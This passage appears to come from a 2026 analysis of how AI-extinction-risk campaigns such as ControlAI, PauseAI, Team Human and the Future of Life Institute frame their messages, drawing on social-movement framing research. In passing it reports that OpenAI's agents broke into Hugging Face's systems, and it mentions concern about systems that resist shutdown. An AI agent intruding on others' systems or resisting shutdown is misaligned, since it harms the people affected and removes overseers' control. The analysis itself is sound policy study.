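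An outside assessment, *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, used data partly supplied by ControlAI to compare its recruitment of British supporters with eight other campaigns, including Greenpeace's Climate Vote. The assessors concluded that more funding for this work was likely to be among the most cost-effective options for people who take extinction from superintelligence seriously. The clearest legislative result is a cross-party amendment to a government bill, tabled by a supporter in the House of Commons in March 2026. It describes superintelligent AI as a danger to national security and international stability that could "escape human oversight", but does not mention extinction in that description. ControlAI also counts its supporters as lawmakers who recognise superintelligence as a threat to national security, which politicians already believe they have a duty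 to address. So although ControlAI prides itself on plain speaking, it amplifies a different belief when it addresses Parliament.

To reach the public, ControlAI pays people who already have an audience. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports that all the videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel drew just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while one paid collaboration drew 1.6 million and an episode it sponsored of the science programme SciShow drew 1.8 million. ControlAI built its own campaign around one danger and one demand, though it is not wholly a single-message group, since it also endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*.

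Team Human fits less neatly. On 3 October 2026 a group of YouTube creators launched it with support from the Center for AI Safety, asking their followers to sign a statement that "AI is moving faster than our ability to control it" and that countries should agree to slow it down. The campaign amplifies the belief that humans should stay in control, which hardly anyone disputes. The pledge doesn't mention extinction, and the campaign's website, *#TeamHuman*, puts it last in a list that begins with fake content online and includes scams, undermined elections and children growing up with algorithms their parents did not choose. One featured creator signed to protect the environment and another to fight misinformation. Because the campaign makes one demand in response to several dangers, it is more like Forsberg's freeze than like ControlAI.

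The creators have more than 300 million subscriptions between them, though Diario TI's *Team Human reúne a creadores de YouTube para pedir límites* (2026) points out that this is not a count of unique people or signatures. The creators were not paid for signing, but the Center for AI Safety separately sponsors some of their videos about AI safety. Diario TI also distinguishes Team Human's request for a slowdown from a prohibition on superintelligence, which weakens the argument that campaigns on extinction risk alone make a single demand. Each campaign is clear about what it wants, but the 2023 signatories asked for extinction risk to be a priority, ControlAI wants a prohibition and Team Human wants a slower pace. A lawmaker who hears from all three could reasonably ask which of these catastrophic-risk advocates want.

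### When the audience sees an ordinary tool

Many people think of AI as software that drafts emails and answers questions. They may want humans to stay in control but see no threat to that control, just as people don't worry about losing control of a spreadsheet. Campaigners can win their agreement in two ways, only one of which changes how they see AI.

The easier way is deference. Someone who knows little about AI may accept that it could cause extinction because Hinton says so. Their trust in experts becomes a reason to worry, but their picture of the technology stays the same, so this is still amplification. Worry based on deference is also fragile, because someone who relies on experts may next hear from those who disagree. The Inquirer reports that most AI experts in academia and industry see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the whole species. Hank Green, the YouTube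 star behind SciShow, made the sponsored episode for ControlAI and interviewed a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone. He said that he took all the points of view seriously but leaned towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us".

The harder way is to change what people think AI is. ControlAI defines superintelligent AI as AI "more powerful than any individual, any company, or any nation", which does not describe a tool. It argues in its report that people and governments will not bear the real costs of preventing superintelligence without "genuine understanding and conviction". ControlAI is therefore seeking a frame transformation, at least among decision-makers, even though its headline relies on trust in experts. One briefing is unlikely to change their view of AI, which may be why the group talks of meeting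 people "systematically and repeatedly".

Researchers could distinguish frame amplification from frame transformation by asking supporters what they would think if the experts changed their minds. If supporters would stop worrying, the campaign only amplified their trust in experts, but if they could still explain why a very capable system might escape control, it changed how they understand AI. No published study of these campaigns seems to have asked this, so the number of each kind of supporter is unknown.

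Jeffrey Ladish, a former Anthropic security engineer who now runs the non-profit Palisade Research, told the creators at a training event that technical terms meant nothing to strangers in bars and airports, but that they wanted to hear more when he said "I think we might all die". Films also make the risk easier to explain. In the Los Angeles Times' *Will 'Coxon Day' save us from AI destruction?* (2026), the columnist Anita Chabria explained it by listing *The Matrix*, *Terminator* and *War Games*. Her readers already knew the story, and she had to persuade them that it could really happen. But people can be curious about a frightening idea without believing it, and an idea they know from films is easy to dismiss as fiction. According to the Inquirer, research by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, found that the public ranked existential risk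 lowest among its potential concerns about AI, below job losses and the effect on relationships.

### The Coxon post

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. In seven posts he accused Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives" in a race to superintelligence. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race* quotes his central claim, that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He said this was not a marketing stunt, and that executives who chose careful words for the press admitted their fear in private. He did not mention bias, misinformation or children. In the long Turkish translation in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, he attributed the danger to the companies' conduct. He thought many people at OpenAI had not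 taken the risk to heart, while those at Anthropic understood it but raced anyway because they expected nobody else to act responsibly.

By 13 September the thread had 169 million views, 28 times as many as Jan Leike's post on resigning from OpenAI (paddo, 2026, *I Agree With Jacob*). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He also conceded that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Paul Christiano, a pioneer of AI safety research, wrote of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont, demanded a ban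 on superintelligent AI and a pause in global development. Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican close to Donald Trump's movement, called for a special session of the House.

Coxon's position made it hard to accuse him of marketing. Peace groups in the 1980s used the same advantage when they invited former members of the defence establishment, such as Admiral Eugene Carroll and Daniel Ellsberg, to speak at their rallies. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* reports him saying in an interview that he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. He still held shares in OpenAI. He also said he had not personally seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of rivals, so his evidence concerned what his colleagues believed and where the race was heading.

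The episode shows that a plain warning of extinction can reach an enormous audience without invoking more familiar harms, contrary to what some sceptics of the single message believe. The warning also drew support from politicians who agree on little else.

It cannot show that the message caused the reaction. The Polish report *„Igrają z naszym życiem”. Matematyk bije na alarm ws. sztucznej inteligencji* (RMF24) gives several other possible causes. On the same day, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics. Two days earlier, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called for a coordinated slowdown. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The same warning might have drawn little attention a year earlier. *One week in AI safety* (2026) records that Mrinank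 Sharma, who led a safeguards team at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 with a letter warning that "the world is in peril". His wording was vaguer than Coxon's, but he also wrote before the Hugging Face attack, so comparing the two cannot separate the effect of the message from the effect of its timing.

View counts on X don't measure how many people saw a post, still less how many it persuaded. Sanders had already appeared in a viral video with Ladish about superhuman AI, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican who spoke out after the post, had long favoured regulation. Coxon amplified a position they already held. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree", and then, in paddo's words, published "a plan to keep building". In Klandermans's terms, there was a good deal of consensus but not yet much action.

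David Meyer, a scholar of protest movements, writes of the campaigns against nuclear weapons that "an event is not a social movement". He argues that attention to the nuclear issue rose and fell in response to changes in politics and technology and to the work of activists who had been organising all along. If AI follows the same pattern, the post's importance will depend on whether organisations recruit people while they are paying attention. A researcher could test this by looking at membership and turnout months later, and at insiders' warnings that few people read.

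### The risk of despair

The most serious objection to campaigning on extinction alone also comes from the nuclear movement, where Benford (1993) found that talk of severity and urgency weakened activists' sense that they could make a difference. He was studying vocabularies of motive, the reasons for joining and staying that activists, recruits and the people around them worked out in conversation. Some combinations of reasons worked against each other, depending on which reasons mattered most to the people concerned. For example, a campaigner who says that the world may end within three years gives people a powerful reason to act, but also a reason to think that acting is useless.

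Benford found an effect on the people who delivered the message, but he did not measure how many listeners the message put off. In 2000 Benford and Snow were still calling for research on how much each vocabulary affects participation. The activists' answer was duty, which works because someone who doubts that a protest will succeed may still feel that a decent person ought to go. Duty can sustain a committed activist but is less likely to attract a stranger. In the Brussels study, the belief that the march could achieve its goal predicted people's intention to go better than agreement with the organisers did.

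Coxon appealed to duty when he asked other researchers whether they should keep their heads down because the technology was coming anyway or use the moment to demand different conditions. He also offered some hope, arguing that the Hugging Face attack had made agreements between American companies more feasible, though he did not think the world was on course to avoid a global race.

Team Human and ControlAI rely more on efficacy. Team Human reminds visitors that countries have cooperated to limit nuclear weapons, protect the ozone layer and eradicate smallpox. ControlAI follows its warning with "We can prevent this risk", and one video it paid for was titled "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You". ControlAI also provides tools for contacting lawmakers, which more than 30,000 people in the United States and Britain have used to send over 160,000 messages.

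Those messages have achieved less than ControlAI's website implies. ControlAI tells visitors that British lawmakers support it "in part, because they have received thousands of messages from people like you". *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* estimates that more than 10,000 emails from British subscribers won over between five and ten lawmakers, at most 8% of the total who support the campaign. Most of the rest came from meetings with staff. Because ControlAI claims to be candid, it has a particular reason not to exaggerate what members of the public can achieve.

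The remedy makes this harder. A worldwide prohibition needs the agreement of rival powers, and supporters may work for years without seeing any part of it happen. Forsberg's freeze had the same difficulty, and she responded by pointing to the prospect of majority support at home. Team Human similarly cites a poll in which 68% backed a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. A campaign that also worked on deepfakes or chatbots could show its supporters a law they had helped to pass.

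## The case for adding present harms to an extinction-risk message

A catastrophic-risk organisation may work on chatbots or jobs to win a law that supporters can point to, but the more common reason is to reach more people. Far more people worry about their work or their children than about extinction, and an organisation that takes up those worries because potential supporters hold them is extending its frame. The Future of Life Institute and PauseAI have both done this, with quite different results.

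One way to judge an extension is to ask what the campaigners' demand would do about each harm they name. The table does this for three texts. The first is the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), usually called the pause letter. The second, PauseAI's *AI is not just coming for your job*, is the main page of a 2026 campaign. The third is the institute's statement launching its advertising campaign, Protect What's Human, in February 2026.

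| Text | Harm named | Place in the sponsor's concerns | What the demand would do about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter | Propaganda and untruth | Added | The pause leaves existing systems alone; watermarking might help |
| Pause letter | Automation of all the jobs | Added, though its scale is extreme | The pause delays it; new institutions would help people cope |
| Pause letter | Nonhuman minds that replace us | Primary | The pause delays it |
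| Pause letter | Loss of control of civilisation | Primary | The pause delays it, and shared safety rules aim to prevent it |
| PauseAI's jobs page | Job loss | Added | A pause limits further automation but restores no jobs |
| PauseAI's jobs page | Automated decisions on loans, bail and diagnosis | Added | Very little, since the systems are already in use |
| PauseAI's jobs page | Human extinction | Primary | A pause aims to prevent it |
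| Protect What's Human | Job loss | Added | Unclear, because the demand is vague |
| Protect What's Human | Intrusion into intimate life | Added | Unclear |
| Protect What's Human | Influence on children | Added | Unclear |

### The pause letter

The institute published the letter on 22 March 2023, days after OpenAI released GPT-4, and 27,565 people had signed it by early May, including Bengio, Russell, Elon Musk and the economist Daron Acemoglu. The letter centres on four questions: whether we should let machines fill our sources of information with "propaganda and untruth", automate every job, create nonhuman minds that could one day replace us, or risk losing control of our civilisation.

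The questions about nonhuman minds and loss of control express the institute's primary frame. In 2015, when Musk gave it $10 million, The Christian Science Monitor's *Elon Musk spends $10 million to stop robot uprising* described it as "working to mitigate existential risks facing humanity". The question about propaganda adds to that frame. The question about jobs is harder to code, for the same reason as in the superintelligence statement. It refers to all the jobs, "including the fulfilling ones", which expresses a fear about humanity's place in the world as much as a fear of redundancy, but many readers probably thought of their own jobs.

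The open letter's main demand was that all AI laboratories stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. If they would not, governments should impose a moratorium. GPT-4 would stay on sale, and people could go on using it to write propaganda. Nine days after the letter, the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) confirmed that the pause would not affect systems already on the market. The pause would therefore help with propaganda and jobs only to the extent that stronger systems would make both problems worse.

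The drafters did address the added harms further down. They asked for watermarking to help people tell real material from synthetic, liability when AI causes harm, and well-funded institutions to cope with economic and political disruption. But these requests are in a list of policies for developers and governments to work out later, with no deadline. Although half of the letter's questions concern the added harms, the demand in its title concerns the primary frame.

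The drafters also cited research on present harms. One footnote lists *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper on the harms of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues, alongside Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Bender, Gebru and their co-authors publicly criticised the letter despite the citation.

### PauseAI's leaflets, protests and jobs campaign

PauseAI gives many reasons for its single demand. In its public statement, it calls on governments to sign an international treaty that pauses the training of the most powerful AI systems. On its website, it sums up the risks as threats to "our democracy, our technology, and our species", and it has separate pages on cybersecurity and the environment. The summary of the environment page moves from an added harm back towards the primary frame. There, PauseAI mentions the immediate harm to people from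 AI's environmental impact, then warns that robots use so much energy that they will speed up the damage.

PauseAI's recruiting material can be much narrower. In one flyer, the group calls it "stunningly reckless" to ignore experts who warn of human extinction, and asks governments to enforce a worldwide pause on the race to superintelligence. This amplifies trust in experts, much as the Center for AI Safety's statement does. The early protests had the same focus. In May 2023 members demonstrated at Google DeepMind and at Microsoft's offices in Brussels to demand a summit on pausing AI development, and in November they went to Bletchley Park during the British government's AI safety summit. TIME's *Why Protesters Around the World Are Demanding a Pause on AI Development* reported protests in thirteen countries.

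PauseAI opens its 2026 jobs campaign page by telling readers that AI companies are trying to automate every job, "including yours", and lists lawyers, teachers, translators and drivers among those at risk. It then calls job loss "only the tip of the iceberg" and moves on to systems that decide who gets a loan, a diagnosis or bail. Extinction comes third, with the warning that researchers do not know how to keep more capable systems under human control. The page is a fully linked message, ordered from what readers know to what they may never have considered.

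PauseAI asks for a pause on the most dangerous systems until their builders can prove to independent evaluators that the systems are safe. A pause would not help a translator who has already lost her clients to software, but it might do a lot for a teacher who fears losing his job to the next generation of systems. PauseAI openly tells readers that this is "not a campaign to save any one job" and that the aim is to keep humans in charge of the future.

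PauseAI's branches do not all agree on this approach. In *One year of PauseAI UK*, the British group argues that it benefits from presenting itself as focused on the risks of future AI, because that draws in people who are worried about them. It also doubts that persuading more of the public is its greatest strength, partly because it expects people to be persuaded mainly by progress in AI. These arguments are close to the case for campaigning on extinction alone.

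Even so, in February 2026 PauseAI marched through London with organisations that campaign on present harms. PauseAI put the turnout at 300 and called the march the largest AI safety protest so far. The partner groups kept their own concerns, so the march was closer to frame bridging than to extension.

### Protect What's Human

The Future of Life Institute moved furthest from its primary frame in its advertising. In its launch statement, Hardin's *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign* (2026), the institute said it could spend up to $8 million, starting in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. Combs (2026), in *Protect what's human*, later reported the figure as $8 million rather than as a maximum. The institute spent $1.2 million on television, streaming and online advertisements in North Carolina, according to Cardinal & Pine's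 *NC ad campaign calls for AI regulations to protect what's human* (2026).

The advertisements praise the hands that built America and tell viewers that a machine cannot take pride in a hard day's work or "teach a son right from wrong". They amplify pride in work and family, which few American voters would reject. In the launch statement, Anthony Aguirre, the institute's chief executive, said that AI was already erasing jobs, creeping into "our most intimate spaces" and influencing young minds. The institute also quoted Megan Garcia, who sued a chatbot company after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, and neither she nor Aguirre mentioned extinction.

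The statement calls for "common-sense safety standards" at both federal and state level but does not specify what they would require. A legislator could meet the demand with a warning label on companion chatbots or with a licence for training advanced systems, and the institute could claim either as a success. Unlike the pause letter, which made an exact demand about broad harms, the statement describes harms that are easy to picture but makes a demand so vague that it is hard to tell whom it would help.

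The campaign has not dropped the institute's older concern entirely. On the Future of Life Institute's *Protect what's human* page, the staff warn of "uncontrollable AI systems designed to replace humans". The word "replace" fits both concerns, since an employer can replace a worker and a superintelligence could replace humanity. Tegmark used it in the same way in March, when he spoke to the news agency AFP about *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*. TAG24's *Left, right, and faithful unite in coalition demanding human control over AI* quotes him on a "race to replace" in which companies openly want to build superintelligence, which by definition could do every human job. A viewer who came because of jobs would then be close to the institute's main worry. The institute's general page about AI also connects present harms to that worry. It names bias and misinformation as major risks of existing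 systems, warns that "there is worse to come" and turns to extinction.

### Why start with jobs and children

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) make the fullest argument for this approach in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They work for the Seismic Foundation, the communications agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They argue that politicians have a reason to act on issues the public ranks as important, while elites and institutions settle the issues that rank low. On AI, the industry has a strong lobby and, in the United States, a sympathetic administration. Polls find broad support for strict regulation, but few people rank AI among the top problems. They conclude that somebody has to make the public care more.

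Advocates of adding present harms doubt that warnings of extinction can build a mass movement. By late 2025 the public had heard such warnings for almost three years, through the pause letter, the Center for AI Safety's statement and the Bletchley summit, but no mass movement had formed. Few people were searching Google for "AI extinction". Searches about AI regulation stayed close to zero until late August 2025, when the press reported the suicide of a teenager, Adam Raine, and his family's lawsuit over a chatbot.

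They give three psychological reasons. People protect themselves from reminders of death by dismissing or avoiding them. They underestimate exponential growth, so a forecast of rapidly accelerating AI seems unrealistic. They also engage poorly with dangers unconnected to their own lives. Nobody has lived through an AI takeover, but a parent can easily imagine losing a child. Trippenbach and his colleagues add that people already concerned about extinction are poor judges of how others will respond because, unlike most people, they reacted to the warning by taking action.

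The nuclear disarmament movement is a counterexample, since it drew huge numbers with a message about annihilation. Trippenbach and his colleagues reply that in 1983, when millions of Americans watched the TV film *The Day After*, many people still remembered bombed cities from the Second World War, and everyone had seen pictures of Hiroshima. Nuclear war was therefore part of human experience in a way that an AI takeover is not.

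The reply is reasonable, but it implies that warnings about AI will get easier to believe as incidents accumulate. Coxon resigned ten months after their paper and two months after the attack on Hugging Face, and his posts drew an enormous number of views without invoking more familiar harms. That is some evidence against the claim that most people will dismiss talk of extinction. It is weaker evidence against their claim about mobilisation, because people can view a post without joining a campaign. They also admit that they inferred the psychological effects from research on other subjects and had no direct experimental evidence for AI. Their own message test, in which existential risk came last of six themes, measured which messages people preferred but not why.

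Public concern about jobs would not by itself reduce the risk of extinction, so Trippenbach and his colleagues also rely on what they call a "spillover" effect. If voters angry about chatbots and suicide pushed a government to act, it could require companies to test systems before release, submit to independent audits, accept liability for harm, and protect whistleblowers. These rules would respond to the suicides, but they would also create inspectors, legal powers and habits of disclosure that a government could later use against catastrophic risks. Trippenbach and his colleagues compare this to environmental policy, where separate worries about air quality, biodiversity and energy eventually formed one agenda, though they call the comparison a heuristic and not a prediction.

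They acknowledge two ways it could fail. A government might restrict chatbots by age, add some content warnings and decide that is enough. Companies might also respond to the campaign by portraying the whole subject as a moral panic. To prevent this, they want campaigners to treat every harm as evidence that AI needs a general system of rules, and to keep pushing after the first law passes.

The step from chatbots to catastrophe is the weakest part of the argument. Knowing how to tell whether a companion app encourages self-harm does not teach an inspector how to tell whether a system would resist shutdown. Rules about what a company must do before release do not stop it from training a dangerous system, and training is the stage that PauseAI and ControlAI want to halt. Liability makes companies pay after harm has occurred, and nobody could sue after an extinction. The spillover argument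 does support the more modest claim that a regulator with staff and legal powers can take on a new task faster than a government can create a new regulator. That would matter a lot if a serious incident suddenly made politicians want to act.

### The case for numbers

Other supporters of a wider message are more concerned with who takes part than with which laws come first. Transformer's 2026 essay *The AI safety movement needs normies* opens with a protest that March, in which people walked past AI offices in San Francisco. Between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people came, mostly men and nearly all white, even though the city has a long history of protest. The essay blames the movement's insularity. For years, people worried about AI risk preferred closed meetings with officials and executives, and left lobbyists and populist politicians to speak to the public.

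Alex McCoy, who works on left-wing coalitions for the advocacy group Humans First, told Transformer that concern about AI safety will never match the industry's money unless it is allied to groups of people who have power of their own. He expects the protests that matter to be about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres. He says people can care about those issues and still believe in "Skynet", the killer AI of the *Terminator* films. McCoy also blames all these problems on unaccountable corporate power, but that changes the diagnosis and so goes beyond extension. *Where is the AI safety movement?*, written for Waging Nonviolence by a member of the research group Social Change Lab, similarly argues that Hollywood strikes and protests over wrongful arrests by face recognition have stayed separate, and that a movement would have to connect them with insiders' warnings of catastrophe.

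The commentator Anton Leicht takes the opposite view. He fears that a movement that tries to address everyone's concerns will drop extinction, because the policies that draw crowds, such as halting data centres, are not the ones that reduce the risk. He also thinks a badly run popular movement could waste AI safety's credible experts and the public's vague support for regulation, which are its two advantages. Transformer replies that extinction already ranks last among the public's worries, so it may need to be combined with other causes to get on the agenda at all. This is a fair answer to the fear that extinction will lose its place in legislation, but it does not address the fear about credibility.

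PauseAI argues in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement* (2026) that even a politician whom experts have persuaded will do nothing if no voter has raised the subject. At a conference PauseAI held in the European Parliament that February, the Belgian member Saskia Bricmont agreed with its position but asked for more public support. PauseAI wants to supply that support, and it thinks politicians judge letters from constituents mostly by how many there are and how much effort they took. If so, an extended frame is attractive because a letter from someone who fears losing their job counts for as much as one from someone who fears extinction, provided both ask for a pause.

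But PauseAI also holds that a movement impresses politicians through unity as well as numbers, and people who join for different reasons may not stay united. Extension has divided other movements for this reason. To guard against this, PauseAI lets its national groups choose their own activities but requires them to accept common positions and messages, and the central body can withdraw the right to use the name. PauseAI also tries to distance itself from general hostility to AI, which is hard to do with a page that begins by telling readers that AI is coming for their job.

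### Sincere concern and the entry point

Two organisations could print the same leaflet about jobs and extinction for different reasons. One might have staff who care about both issues and would work on either, while the other's staff care about extinction and mention jobs because people will listen to that. Readers can't tell the two apart from the leaflet, so they have to look at what else each organisation does.

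The Future of Life Institute claims to care about both present harms and extinction. In the FAQ to its pause letter, staff answer "Absolutely not" to the question of whether the institute is unconcerned about present harms. They call discrimination, misinformation and harm to workers "deeply concerning", and list work they had supported on such problems, including the European Union's AI Act and American action against misleading claims about AI. They wrote this during a public row, so it proves little by itself. The institute's partnership with Florida is better evidence. The partnership is to produce a training curriculum for crisis counsellors and a form on which residents can report harm from AI companion apps. Neither helps prevent extinction, so the institute has little reason to do the work unless it cares about the affected families, or at least values the goodwill of the state's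 governor, Ron DeSantis.

Campaigners who use present harms as an entry point are often just as open about it. John Sherman, a former television producer who now runs a group that explains AI risk to the public, told Transformer that his main concern was extinction and that "we have to take side roads to get to the destination". PauseAI has described its jobs campaign to potential donors as an accessible way into a deeper conversation about catastrophic risk. Trippenbach and his colleagues recommend a variant in which supporters never need to share the concern about catastrophic risk. A parent who wants safer chatbots can go on wanting only that, as long as the law she helps to pass also covers catastrophic risks.

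Organisers have long attracted people with things unrelated to their cause. Disarmament groups in Austin put on punk bands, and nobody who came for the music could complain of deceit, because a concert implies nothing about what a group will work on. But someone who reads a group's leaflet about job loss will reasonably suppose that the group intends to do something about jobs. If she joins and finds that every meeting is about superintelligence, and that the group has no policy on redundancy pay or retraining, she has reason to feel deceived.

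Her complaint corresponds to two of the conditions that Benford and Snow set for a credible frame. One is consistency, which an entry-point campaign almost inevitably strains, because its staff tell the public that jobs matter and tell donors that jobs are a way to interest people in extinction risk. Both audiences can read both messages, and so can journalists and opponents. The mismatch between harms and demands in the table is also a consistency problem, since a critic can ask why a group that says it is worried about loans and bail has asked for nothing that would change either.

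The other condition is that the audience trusts the speaker. Coxon was persuasive partly because he seemed to have nothing to gain. A campaigner who uses other people's worries to recruit for his own cause loses that advantage and may make people doubt his sincere warnings about extinction. People already have limited trust in AI safety. Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, told a survey of experts that outsiders struggle to judge how far to believe the field's stated motives, especially when those motives lead to the same results as deliberately seeking power. The investor Marc Andreessen has dismissed efforts to publicise AI risk as "propaganda" paid for with "unaccountable dark money". An advertisement about fathers and sons, from an institute that Silicon Valley's leaders already accuse of doomerism, is easy for such critics to dismiss in the same way.

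Disclosure reduces the danger. Anyone who reads PauseAI's jobs page to the end learns about the extinction risk, and learns that the campaign is not meant to save particular jobs. A voter in Iowa who sees only a television advertisement for Protect What's Human learns neither the institute's main concern nor what it wants the legislature to do. She could find both online in a few minutes, so the institute is not hiding them. A demand that would help her even if superintelligence never arrived would protect the institute better than a fuller explanation. By that measure, the counsellor training in Florida is a sounder extension than the advertisements, though it reaches far fewer people.

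It is uncertain whether present harms work as an entry point. PauseAI reports that its French branch collected more than seventy personal testimonies and brought in six partner organisations during the jobs campaign. It also reports that people who joined the London march because of present harms had come round to the demand for a pause by the end. PauseAI ran both the campaign and the march, so its reports are not independent, and people can support a pause without fearing extinction.

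One organiser who spent about a year at PauseAI's global body reached the opposite conclusion. He had expected recruits who joined over deepfakes or copyright to become concerned about extinction later, as people who give up meat for environmental reasons often come to accept the moral argument. Instead he found people with those concerns harder to recruit. When the administrators of a Facebook group with 80,000 members opposed to AI-generated art shared PauseAI's material, he saw no response, and media campaigns on copyright attracted little attention. His experience predates the jobs campaign, and artists may have wanted stronger action on copyright than a pause could offer. He now thinks that PauseAI can protest about a current issue, such as Google DeepMind's broken safety commitments, only if the signs and speeches make extinction the main reason to care.

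## The case for coalitions that keep their separate concerns

A catastrophic-risk organisation can reach people worried about their jobs without campaigning on jobs itself. Through frame bridging, it can agree on a few demands with a trade union that already campaigns on jobs, while each partner keeps its own account of the danger.

The approach avoids the main weakness of an entry-point campaign, because nobody would accuse a teachers' union of mentioning children just to interest people in superintelligence. Partners also bring their own recruiters. In the Brussels study, the strongest predictor of whether someone intended to march was whether anyone had asked them to. A teacher is more likely to agree if a union colleague asks than if a stranger handing out leaflets about extinction does.

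### Agreement without shared reasons

Jürgen Gerhards and Dieter Rucht's *Mesomobilization* (1992) studies alliances of this kind by comparing two campaigns in West Berlin, one against Ronald Reagan's visit in 1987 and the other against a meeting of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank in 1988. Mesomobilization is their word for the work of groups that mobilise other groups instead of individuals. Organisers had to arrange practical matters and offer an interpretation of each event to which feminists, peace activists and environmentalists could attach their own complaints. This underlies the hypothesis that a frame covering more problems reaches more groups, provided campaigners can connect the problems plausibly.

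The connection was fairly easy to make in West Berlin, because most of the groups were on the left and already distrusted the governments and banks they were protesting against. An alliance about AI that includes both Steve Bannon and progressive Democrats has no such shared outlook. The comparison also can't show that a narrower frame would have drawn smaller crowds, because both campaigns drew large ones.

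In *Bridging the gap* (2021), Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas offered a way round this problem. They wanted researchers working on near-term and long-term problems with AI to cooperate through what the legal scholar Cass Sunstein called incompletely theorised agreements, in which people settle what to do and leave aside why. An economist, a priest and a biologist, for example, might all vote to protect the same forest without agreeing on what makes it valuable. Stix and Maas argued that the two groups of researchers could work together on selected policies in this way while keeping their own perspectives.

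Such coalitions work best while their demands stay general. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how one could break down. Someone worried about discrimination might want developers to remove bias and toxicity from training data, while someone worried about existential risk might think this useless. The two could campaign together for a law on safety testing and then disagree about what to test.

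### Who wrote and signed the Pro-Human AI Declaration

The Future of Life Institute tried to build such an agreement in 2026 with *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*. Nguyen (2026) reports in *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* that about 90 people gathered in a New Orleans hotel in January, and that none of them knew who else was coming until they arrived. Max Tegmark had invited the participants who spoke to her. One of them, Joe Allen of Humans First, had also been invited to an earlier trial meeting in Manhattan.

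The event page for the declaration lists staff from organisations concerned mainly with catastrophic risk, including PauseAI's American branch, the Center for AI Safety and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It also lists people from the American Civil Liberties Union, the conservative Heritage Foundation, trade union bodies, churches and groups founded by bereaved parents, such as Megan Garcia's.

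Nobody came from the AI companies. Emilia Javorsky, who directs the institute's futures programme, told Nguyen that the organisers had deliberately excluded them because she had seen corporate interests take over other events through their size and funding. In 2017 the institute had included people from AI companies, and Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis were among those who endorsed its 23 Asilomar principles for AI research.

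The result, which the institute published on 4 March 2026, has 33 principles under five themes. Dawn's report of the launch gave 34, perhaps because a workshop draft lists the principle about honest claims for AI systems twice. The table matches each theme with the people it serves best. These matches are a judgement, and several principles serve more than one group.

| Theme | Principles | Examples | Whom it serves best |
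|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping humans in charge | 7 | No superintelligence without scientific consensus and public buy-in; an off-switch; no systems that resist shutdown | Catastrophic-risk advocates |
| Avoiding concentration of power | 6 | No AI monopolies; shared prosperity; no bailouts | Trade unions, progressive groups, small businesses |
| Protecting the human experience | 7 | No emotional exploitation of children; testing chatbots for effects on suicidal thoughts; labels on AI content | Parents, teachers, churches |
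| Human agency and liberty | 6 | No legal personhood for AI; rights over personal data | Privacy and civil liberties groups, religious conservatives |
| Responsibility and accountability | 7 | Liability for developers; criminal penalties for some executives; independent safety standards | Consumer groups, bereaved families, catastrophic-risk advocates |

One principle would serve two groups at once by imposing criminal penalties on executives responsible for "prohibited child-targeted systems or ones causing catastrophic harm". A bereaved parent and a catastrophic-risk advocate could both want that law without discussing each other's reasons. Elsewhere the drafters kept the demands separate, asking for independent review before anyone develops highly autonomous systems that may be hard to control, and for tests of chatbots before release. A legislature could grant either request and ignore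 the other, so each partner has to hope that the others will keep campaigning after their own demands are met.

The supporters are unusually mixed. Hardin's *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition* (2026), the launch release, lists the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders, the consumer group Public Citizen and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. The individuals included Bannon, Susan Rice, the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader, Yoshua Bengio and more than a hundred others. The list has since grown to more than 900 individuals and 300 organisations. Ben Cumming, the institute's head of communications, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that this was "the only issue" on which Bannon, Nader, the broadcaster Glenn Beck and Bernie Sanders were fighting for the same thing.

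They managed it partly by leaving things out. The word "extinction" does not appear in the declaration, although the preamble warns of an "influential fringe" that wants to alter or replace humanity. No principle deals with racial or sexual discrimination by AI systems either, the harm that many present-harm advocates have spent their careers documenting. The drafters have not explained this omission, but conservatives and progressives in the United States disagree sharply about discrimination, and a principle on it might have put off some signatories. According to Nguyen, some 94% of those at the meeting approved even the least popular position, a level of agreement that is easier to reach without the most divisive subjects.

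### Bridging, or extension with partners attached?

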